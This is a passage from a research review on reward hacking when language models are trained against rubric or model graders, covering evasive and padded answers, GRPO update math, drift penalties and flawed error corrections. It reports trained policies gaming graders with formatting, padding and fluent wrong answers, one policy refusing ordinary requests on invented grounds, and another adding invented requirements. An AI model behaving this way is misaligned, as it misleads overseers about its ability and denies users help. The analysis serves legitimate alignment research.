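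Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The researchers attribute this to the weighted sum, in which a correct decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink water can earn the same number of points. A policy that misses the decision can make up the points with a few easy additions. Grader error may also explain part of the result, because the grader could have given credit for the deleted advice. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this kind of error "vacuous credit".

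A model can also earn a high reward by making true, general statements that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a policy rewarded for the accuracy and number of facts in its answers. Both measures rose, but graders preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 36.9% of comparisons. The researchers found that the policy had inflated both measures by adding correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. The reward was not a rubric, and the added statements were claims of a sort, but the result is closer to evasion than most of the evidence from rubrics because the policy scored well with true statements that did little to answer the question.

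### What graders prefer without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer. They used the three models from their reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to compare the original model with the one trained in medicine under the stronger grader. When the panel models applied the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they saw the question and both answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

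The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in grader strength can't explain the reversal. In the comparison without a rubric, the graders saw each pair of answers in both orders and scored them from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
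|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness, which presence criteria reward most directly, clearly improved. The instructions may have exaggerated the overall decline, because graders had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is defensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the trained model had learned to write.

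Other researchers have since found the same reversal. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same base model on the same medical prompts, but used a different grader and rewarded only the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-5.4, again without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answers in 3.1% of comparisons. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used different models and instructions, two graders preferred the untrained model's answers in about 66% and 94% of the medical pairs in which they reached a stable decision.

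The reversal does not appear in every field. In the same study, both graders overwhelmingly preferred the trained model for writing and leaned towards it for dialogue. They disagreed sharply about science. Longer, more complete answers may be more welcome in some kinds of task than in others.

### Longer answers and the limits of the evidence

The trained model in the Scale AI comparison wrote answers nearly three times as long as before, with more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. It hacked the rubric, since its score rose while its answers got worse by the graders' own overall judgement. This is not evidence that the model became evasive, because its answers made too many claims.

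Long answers can still fail readers much as evasive ones do. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call the emergency services. The answer would pass a criterion that checks only whether the instruction is present, but someone in an emergency might not read that far.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' composition helps explain the decline in quality, because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Over training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the researchers tracked answers to the same prompts through training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had almost no correlation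 with length. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a larger proportion of them.

These links are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not train one policy on a balanced rubric and another on a lopsided one. The HealthBench results fit their explanation, since the rubrics there give more weight to absence criteria and the rubric-based judgments conflicted less often with those of graders who saw no rubric. But those graders also found a smaller decline in quality on HealthBench. The rubrics' composition cannot explain the smaller decline, because the graders never saw the rubrics and the policy was the same.

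Later experiments suggest that the balance of weights is at most part of the cause. When Ryu and colleagues increased the weights of the absence criteria, the trained model's win rate against the original model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and its answers were almost as long as before. On HealthBench prompts, its win rate fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%. Larger weights can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so rubrics with more kinds of absence criteria might still do better.

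How the scorer combines the criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured appropriateness with physician-written HealthBench criteria that were kept out of training. Standard rubric training cut this score from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When the researchers grouped the training criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, appropriateness after training was 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. In a separate run, they still summed the criteria but tripled the weights of critical ones and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate ones. Appropriateness in that run was 25.3.

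## How training finds evasive wording and spreads it

A grader that passes evasive answers affects training this way only after the policy writes one. The wording then spreads only if it tends to score better than the policy's other answers to the same question.

### When evasion pays

Suppose a grader simply passes or fails each answer. Let $p$ be the chance that a committed answer is right, $b$ the rate at which the grader fails right answers, and $f$ the rate at which it passes committed answers that are wrong. A committed answer can pass because it is right and the grader recognises this, which has probability $p(1-b)$. It can also pass because it is wrong and the grader misses the error, which has probability $(1-p)f$. If the grader passes evasive answers at a rate $e$, evasion scores better on average when

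$$e > p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

The right-hand side is the threshold that evasive wording has to beat. As an illustration, the table works it out for three imaginary graders.

| Chance that a committed answer is right | Accurate grader ($b = f = 0.05$) | Fails half of right answers ($b = 0.5$, $f = 0.05$) | Passes half of wrong answers ($b = 0.05$, $f = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
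| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Under the accurate grader, a vague wording that passes 60% of the time would earn more reward than a direct answer on questions that the policy gets right 20% of the time, but less on questions that it gets right 80% of the time. The pressure to evade is therefore greatest on hard questions.

The other two columns show that the grader's treatment of committed answers also matters. If a grader fails many right answers, as Llama-3-8B did in the EMBER tests when those answers expressed doubt, evasion can score better than committing even at much lower pass rates. Passing many wrong answers has the opposite effect, because a confident guess then succeeds often enough to be the better choice. The same comparison applies to rubrics, with average scores in place of pass rates.

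### One update, worked through

Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a hard question, two evasive and six committed. Both evasive answers pass, but only one committed answer does. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of +1.29 and each failing answer −0.77. The evasive answers average +1.29, while the committed ones average (1.29 − 5 × 0.77)/6, or −0.43. The update reinforces the committed answer that passed but makes the five that failed less likely, and overall it moves the policy towards evasion.

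On an easy question, both evasive answers might pass along with five of the six committed ones. Each passing answer would then get an advantage of only +0.38. In general, when a fraction $q$ of a group passes, each passing answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which increases as fewer answers pass. An evasive answer that is the only one of eight to pass gets +2.65.

A rare evasive wording can spread quickly because, on a hard question, it may be the only answer that earns any reward, so a single sample produces a large update. That update makes the wording more common, which gives later updates more samples to reinforce. This feedback could help explain why Mahmoud and colleagues saw wrongly credited answers become more common as training went on. Evasive wording may also transfer unusually well between questions, since "It depends on several individual factors" fits thousands of medical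 prompts, while the right answer to one prompt is usually wrong for the next.

Evasive wording stops spreading when nearly every answer in a group passes, because the advantages then fall to zero. The reward then doesn't push the policy back toward committed answers either.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed the effect of difficulty directly. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using several model graders that compared its answers with reference answers. They tracked 14 kinds of junk answer that such graders sometimes pass, including a lone "{" and the bare claim that the answer is correct. These two examples contain no mathematics, but they are not evasive wording.

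The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problem set, one hard and one easy. In 7 pairs, the policy adopted a junk answer on the hard problems, and it never did so on the easy ones. The graders passed junk answers equally often on both sets, but early in training, a junk answer that passed received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

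In three of their other runs, training later replaced the first junk answer to spread with one that the grader passed more often. If evasive wording behaves similarly, training would keep replacing vague phrases that work with ones that the grader passes more reliably, provided the policy still samples them.

### Why the starting frequency matters

GRPO learns only from answers the policy has sampled, so it cannot reinforce a wording that never appears, even if the grader would pass it. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, which hosts model training, describes how quickly a small model took up words that it initially used at different rates. Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward went to stories that contained a particular word. The table shows how often each word appeared before training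 and how many of the 100 training steps it took for half of the stories to contain it.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The rarer words took longer to spread during training, but they still spread. The delay grew faster among the rarest words. A fivefold drop in frequency from "forgotten" to "midnight" added 7 steps, while a similar drop from "midnight" to "copper" added 27. The lowest frequencies are rough estimates because they are based on only one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

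Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because every word in the table had appeared before training. Training may also make a wording reachable by reinforcing something similar. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points as the model wrote different kinds of story to fit the word in.

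In a related set of runs, the rewarded word was "silver" and the prompts set strict rules for the text. The word was rare at first, then spread to about half of the answers over roughly 20 steps, and eventually to nearly all of them. A long period with little visible change is therefore weak evidence that a policy has found nothing to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports scores that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

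The difficulty of the visible task also changed how fast "silver" spread. It reached half of the answers in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward and almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit on seven rules and could improve gradually, and 47 steps when the model already had full marks on the visible task.

That last result probably would not apply to evasion. An answer can contain "silver" and still follow every rule, so the model can get the bonus for the word on top of full marks. An evasive answer has no chance of being right, so evasion would not raise the score where committed answers nearly always pass. The keyword runs support the general link between starting frequency and uptake, but the number of steps is a poor guide to how fast evasive wording would spread.

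Whether a junk answer spreads depends on both how often the policy gives it before training and how often the grader wrongly passes it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates for each junk answer. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy took up a junk answer, the first one to spread had the highest product. It had the highest false-pass rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest frequency in only 2.

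To get these results, the researchers had to plant the junk answers in an earlier stage of training. The original model had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three comparison runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Evasive wording is probably much more frequent from the start, because cautious phrases are ordinary English and common in the text that models learn from.

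Training settings also matter. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 runs in which models could earn rewards through loopholes in coding tasks. Policies that exploited the loopholes more often before training did not always reach a 50% exploitation rate sooner. The learning rate, prompt order and the number of answers sampled per prompt all changed the timing. Sampling more answers sped up the exploitation, and ordering prompts from easy to hard made it worse.

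Some wording may spread early because it accompanies good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a hidden bonus to a rubric grader's scores for one feature at a time, such as specific words, blessings or self-praise. The policy learned to use the feature in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. The researchers attributed the two failures to the rarity of those features. Among the six, features that had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones tended to spread sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers.

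Six cases cannot establish this, and none of the features was evasive. But GRPO reinforces a whole answer at once, and good medical advice also contains phrases such as "it depends on your circumstances". Training could therefore make these phrases more common while still rewarding good answers, and evasive uses of them would then start at a higher frequency.

### What policies learn when the grader has no reference answer

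The clearest experiments on scores that rise without a gain in ability used graders that received a question and an answer but no correct answer for comparison. The policies in these experiments learned to write fluent answers that made definite but wrong claims.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the model Qwen3-4B grade its own answers to grade-school maths problems. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred answer was one the model had passed and the other was one it had failed. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed the model's usual reasoning.

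Over two rounds of training, the pass rate on 1,319 held-out problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In an otherwise identical control, Zhou preferred answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy then rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the grader's verdicts caused the inflated pass rate.

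The size of the possible gap follows from the formula for the pass rate of committed answers. Subtracting accuracy $p$ from that pass rate gives

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)f - p = (1-p)f - pb \le 1-p$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore appear up to 80 percentage points better than it is, while one that is right 84% of the time can appear at most 16 points better. When Zhou allowed full reasoning, accuracy started at 83.6% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. Hard tasks are also the most exposed to confident errors.

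Chance also affects the result. When Zhou repeated the experiment with five runs of a Gemma model, the pass rate rose significantly in three of them and stayed roughly level in the other two.

In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is worst when the grader is weaker than the policy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style maths, with the smaller Flash Lite as the grader. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Weakening the grader further sped up the hacking.

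This leaves open whether the gap between the two models causes the hacking or whether a weak grader is easy to fool whatever policy it grades. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations with 12 pairings of policy and grader. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the graders had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Each grader read a grade-school maths problem and a solution, then judged whether the final answer was correct with a yes or no. A control used the same GRPO settings but rewarded answers that matched the correct label. The table shows the pairings with three Qwen2.5 graders, and the control, over 150 steps.

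| Policy | Source of the reward | Share of held-out answers the grader passed | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B grader | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B grader | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B grader | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Correct labels | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B grader | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B grader | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
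| 1.5B | 7B grader | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Correct labels | – | 61% → 65% |

The share of passed answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. No pairing raised accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on average, even at its best point in training. On a larger set of 500 problems, the control, which used correct labels, raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so this policy could have improved with a better reward. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even with correct labels, so the graders can't explain its lack of improvement, though the weakest ones can still explain its steep decline when trained with them.

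In both comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the policy whose grader was further ahead of it fooled that grader sooner. If the gap determined how long this took, that policy should have needed at least as long as the other. The 0.5B policy fooled its 3B grader about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled its 7B grader, even though the 3B grader was further ahead of its policy.

Graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less deeply by the end (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker (−0.30), but 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. The results also do not refute Kenton and colleagues, because only one grader was smaller than its policy, and that grader solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

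A grader's size did not guarantee that it would resist hacking. Among graders with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the eventual depth of hacking, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. In one answer that fooled the Qwen grader, the model correctly worked out the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41.

The threshold for evasion may explain why these policies learned to make confident errors. By the end of Zhou's training, the grader passed about 90% of wrong answers and 94% of committed answers overall, so evasive wording would have increased reward only if it passed more often than that. A grader with a reference answer or a specific rubric should catch more definite errors. Guessing would then earn less reward, and evasion would become more advantageous if the grader still passed vague answers. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

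### No intent to deceive is needed

Training on a grader's scores favors answers that pass, and this selection alone can create a gap between score and ability. Zhou showed this with Qwen3-1.7B without training it, so the model could not have learned to mislead anyone. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then acted as grader and picked one it judged correct. Choosing from all 16 solutions instead of taking one at random widened the gap between the grader's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

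Training spread rewarded words in a similar way in the keyword runs, even though Prime Intellect never told the model about the hidden reward. Telling the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours unexpectedly made "silver" take off sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64. With a 3B model, it took 53 steps instead of 66. These are small models, and a more capable one might follow such an instruction, but a developer shouldn't assume that telling a policy to be direct will outweigh a reward for being vague.

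### What a drift penalty can prevent

GRPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalize drift from a reference model, often the model as it was before training. For each answer the trained model gives, take the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained model's answers. Suppose the reference model evades a question 1% of the time, and training raises this to 100% without changing how the evasive answers are worded. Each evasive answer is now 100 times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

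If the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward per nat, the total penalty for this change is 0.46. On the hard question under the accurate grader, committed answers pass 23% of the time, so an evasive wording that always passes gains 0.77, which is more than the penalty. On the easy question the gain is only 0.23, so the penalty would prevent the full switch to evasion. It would also prevent the full switch on the hard question if the wording had started at 0.01%, because the penalty would then be 0.92.

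A drift penalty therefore works best against answers that the original model would hardly ever give, such as strings of symbols. It protects less against evasive answers, which are fluent sentences that the model may already write fairly often. It also penalizes good changes, because learning to answer correctly moves the policy too. Where correct answers are as rare as evasive ones, a penalty strong enough to stop evasion would also hold back that learning.

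A pull towards the original model has not always prevented false gains. DPO has one built in, and the pass rate in Zhou's main experiment still rose by 22 percentage points without any gain in accuracy. Wang trained without a drift penalty but measured the drift in some runs when the hacking reached a depth of 0.3. By then, the 0.5B policy had drifted only 5.0 to 7.3 nats with the 3B grader, while the 1.5B policy had drifted 13.5 to 15.8 nats with the 7B grader. A limit of 10 nats would have stopped the 1.5B policy before it reached that depth, but not the 0.5B policy.

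## How a rise in the score passes for a gain in ability

When a policy's pass rate rises from 36% to 64% during training, the pass rate alone cannot show how much of the rise is a gain in ability, and neither can several common checks.

### The pass rate mixes ability with grader error

Let $S$ be the observed pass rate and $a$ the policy's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that meet the requirement. The grader fails a share $b$ of those good answers and passes a share $f$ of all the others. Then

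$$S = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

This is the earlier formula for committed answers, except that $f$ now covers every answer that misses the requirement, whether wrong or evasive.

With $a = 0.30$, $b = 0.05$ and $f = 0.10$, the pass rate is 0.285 + 0.07, or 0.355. If $f$ rises to 0.50, the pass rate becomes 0.285 + 0.35, or 0.635, while accuracy stays at 30%. If $f$ had stayed at 0.10, the policy would have needed an accuracy of about 63% to reach the same score.

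The false-pass rate $f$ can rise without any change to the grader if training makes more of the policy's failed answers evasive. Suppose the grader passes 10% of wrong committed answers and 60% of evasive ones. Before training, none of the policy's failed answers are evasive, so $f$ is 0.10. After training, 80% of them are, so $f$ rises to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50.

Wang measured such a rise with fluent wrong answers. For each pairing of policy and grader, Wang set a pass mark that 80% of right answers reached before training, then kept it fixed. The share of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers above that mark rose from 27% before training to 86% in steps 101 to 150 with the 3B grader, and from 16% to 47% with the 7B grader.

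### Why a correction based on old errors fails

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the accuracy:

$$a = \frac{S - f}{1 - b - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for model graders. People label a calibration sample of answers as right or wrong, and the developer compares the grader's verdicts with those labels to estimate $b$ and $f$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and its sampling error for large samples.

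The method fails if the developer estimates the grader's error rates from a calibration sample of the untrained model's answers and then applies them to the trained model. In the example, the old rates correctly turn the first pass rate into (0.355 − 0.10)/0.85, or 0.30. But they turn the second into (0.635 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 0.63, although the true accuracy is still 0.30. The correction enlarges the false gain from 28 percentage points in the raw score to 33. If the developer labeled a fresh sample of the trained model's answers, they would find the new false-pass rate of 0.50, and the formula would give (0.635 − 0.50)/0.45, or 0.30.

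Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a grader's previously measured error rates remain valid for new answers if its verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Training against a grader tends to break that condition, because it reinforces any other feature of an answer that makes a pass more likely.

Fiedler compared different models, not one model before and after training, but the problem is the same. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as $J = 1 - b - f$, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the grader Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models in these tests could produce a confident ranking that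 placed the more accurate model below the other.

Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In one of Fiedler's simulations, $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and applying the same correction to both gave a more biased comparison than the raw scores did. Fiedler recommends checking $J$ separately for each model. A developer who follows this advice should treat the policy after training as a new model.

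### A test score that rose from 5% to 95%

Jinyan Su's blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (April 2026) describes the best-documented accident of this kind. Su and co-workers were studying how to combine rewards so that a model learns to abstain on unanswerable questions without losing its other skills. They trained each of four models with each of four reward mixtures, and one of the 16 runs went wrong.

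That run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o graded the answers with the SimpleQA prompt, and only those marked "correct" earned a reward. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the pass rate rose from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, whose questions were not used in training. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

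Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. At the end of training, GPT-4o passed 31.3% of the policy's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

| Out of 150 SimpleQA answers | Untrained Qwen3-4B | After training on HotpotQA only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by GPT-4o | 8 | 47 |
| Passed and contained the reference answer | 7 | 7 |
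| Passed without containing it | 1 | 40 |
| Contained it, whether or not they passed | 12 | 10 |

The number of passed answers that contained the reference answer didn't change. If only answers containing it count as right, the false-pass rate rose from 1 in 138 to 40 in 140, or from 0.7% to 29%. A correction based on the untrained model's error rates would put the trained model's accuracy at about 53%. That estimate is based on very few right answers, but it shows how badly the correction can go wrong outside an invented example.

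The post gives two figures for the same run, 95% from the training curve and 31.3% from the fixed sample, which Su calls the cleaner snapshot. Su doesn't explain why they differ so much. The 31.3% is safer to use because the later checks apply to those answers. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the passed answers, but the table gives it as a share of all answers, and only the table's version fits the other numbers.

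Grading the same answers again did not expose the error. In five repeat gradings, GPT-4o passed 32% to 34% of the SimpleQA answers, and across the two tests it gave 95% to 97% of answers the same grade every time.

The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers had a "Key context" section with fabricated content, compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether this format caused the passes, Su had GPT-4o restructure answers from several models without changing what they said, then grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the restructuring.

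| Source of the answers | Test | Passed as written | Passed after GPT-4o reformatted them | Passed after GPT-5 reformatted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
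| Trained on a mixture of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the pass rate of the ordinary answers every time, but it lowered the pass rate of the suspect policy's answers in three of four tests. Su takes those drops as a sign that the suspect answers' format already suited the grader almost perfectly. The fourth result, a 10-point rise on SimpleQA, doesn't fit that explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can also answer many of the questions themselves, so either could have added a correct answer while restructuring the text. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer, so it remains uncertain how much of the effect came from the format.

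This exploit relied on formatting rather than evasion. The post describes wrong answers in an appealing layout and gives no evidence that the policy avoided committing to a claim.

Su's group then switched to a five-line prompt that has the grader judge only whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. They have since trained many more configurations without seeing the problem again. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because only one run in 16 had failed under the old one. If each new run still had a 1 in 16 chance of failing, 16 runs would all avoid failure 36% of the time. That chance would not drop below 5% until 47 runs, and the post does not give the number of new runs. The group also uses the new grader for both training and evaluation, so a slower exploit could go unnoticed.

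### Outputs that also fooled other graders

In Su's experiment, GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the test, so a different grader might have caught the false passes. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026, shows that a different grader can fail too.

Yixin Liu and colleagues used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as their gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict the scores from 0 to 9 that it gave to answers, and then used these smaller models as graders during training. Some of the graders gave a score immediately. Others had learned from the gold standard's reasoning and reasoned in writing before giving a score.

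Policies trained with the immediate graders eventually earned close to full marks from them, but their scores from the gold-standard grader fell, which showed that the gain was false. For policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning graders, the gold-standard scores rose too, which would normally count as success. By reading more than 100 outputs from one Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, the researchers found that it consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text endorsing the refusal.

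The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a grader that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard technical prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. Policies built on two other models scored lower, so the result may depend heavily on the starting model.

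The training graders had looked reliable beforehand. On a fixed set of answers, the 8B reasoning grader's scores agreed closely with the gold standard's (0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). A 14B immediate grader that also received rubrics reached 0.90, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's prompt several times to target the refusal pattern, but the gold standard kept giving these outputs high scores.

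These refusals are closer to evasion than Su's formatted answers are, since they give the user nothing and still earn top marks. But they are open refusals with extra text aimed at the grader, and the study did not test which part earned the score. It also doesn't show how a merely vague answer would have scored.

### Why common checks can miss the problem

A test on new questions guards against memorised answers, but wording that earns false passes on the training questions can earn them on the new ones too. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relies mainly on such a test. Its training and held-out scores rose together, but the same grader produced both, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader could have produced the same result. The researchers rightly conclude only that the improvement was not confined to the training prompts, and they acknowledge that they had not yet compared the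 grader with people or other graders.

Grading each answer several times and averaging the verdicts reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct errors the grader makes consistently. If the grader passes a vague answer every time, the average of five verdicts is still a pass. A narrow confidence interval around the pass rate doesn't rule out such errors either if it reflects only the number of questions and gradings.

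A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes. If two graders have the error rates from the example after training ($b = 0.05$ and $f = 0.50$) and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about half of the failed answers and about 38% of all answers, which should alert the developer. If they pass the same failed answers, both will give a pass rate of 63.5%, and their agreement will seem to confirm that score.

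Checking scores with a second model grader often works. In the Scale AI study, Mahmoud and colleagues reported that the stronger reference panel's scores levelled off while the weak training grader's scores kept climbing. In the reasoning-grader study, the training graders had learned to imitate the gold standard, so it is unsurprising that they shared weaknesses with it. That imitation doesn't fully explain why GPT-4.1 also misjudged the outputs, though OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

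The right check also depends on what the policy has learned. Su's simple search for the reference answer exposed the formatting exploit, but it would miss a policy that lists every candidate answer, as in the earlier vitamin example.

### What developers have reported

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a false gain. OpenAI trained o4-mini to read descriptions of medical cases and reply with a single phrase, such as the name of a treatment. GPT-4.1 compared the reply with a reference answer and added up points, including 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same disease family and 0.15 for partly overlapping terms.

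Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, without any improvement in clinical accuracy. The model had begun to pad its phrases with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was aspirin, for example, it added a dose and a second drug. This resembles listing several candidate answers, because more content gives the grader more chances to find a match. But the padded answers were not evasive, because they added claims instead of avoiding them.

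OpenAI then wrote a stricter grading prompt with worked examples and trained the model again. On 100 test cases, the new model's average score over three runs was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini. In its guide, OpenAI describes this as a gain of about five points in accuracy, with signs of stronger medical reasoning. However, the grader used in training also produced these scores. A separate text-matching measure barely improved, which OpenAI expected because that measure rewards exact wording. The gain could be real, but the published results don't show whether it is. OpenAI had used another model, o3, to check the grader, and says expert review is essential.

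*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a case closer to evasion, in which researchers deliberately trained models to give dangerous advice. GPT-4.1-mini graded how dangerous each answer was, and more dangerous answers were supposed to earn more reward. Some models satisfied a simple version of this reward while attributing the advice to a special mode with an invented name. The researchers added a "hedged" verdict worth zero, partly to keep this distancing from obscuring the mechanism they wanted to study. Training can therefore reward answers in which a model distances itself from what it says. This isn't an example of a false gain in ability, though, because the models still gave the advice.

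None of these accounts attributes a rising score to noncommittal answers. The false gains came from formatting, padding, and refusals combined with text aimed at the grader. An example involving noncommittal answers may exist in a developer's system card (the document that accompanies a new model) or in unpublished training logs, but for now the link between evasive wording and a false capability gain is inferred from the mechanism and these related cases.

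### When part of the gain is real

Ability and grader error can increase together, so a developer who finds evasive wording in a trained policy can be wrong to dismiss the whole rise in its score. In the first example, at least three changes would produce the rise in pass rate from 0.355 to 0.635.

| What changed | Accuracy $a$ | False-pass rate $f$ | Pass rate $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.355 |
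| Only grader error | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.635 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.635 |
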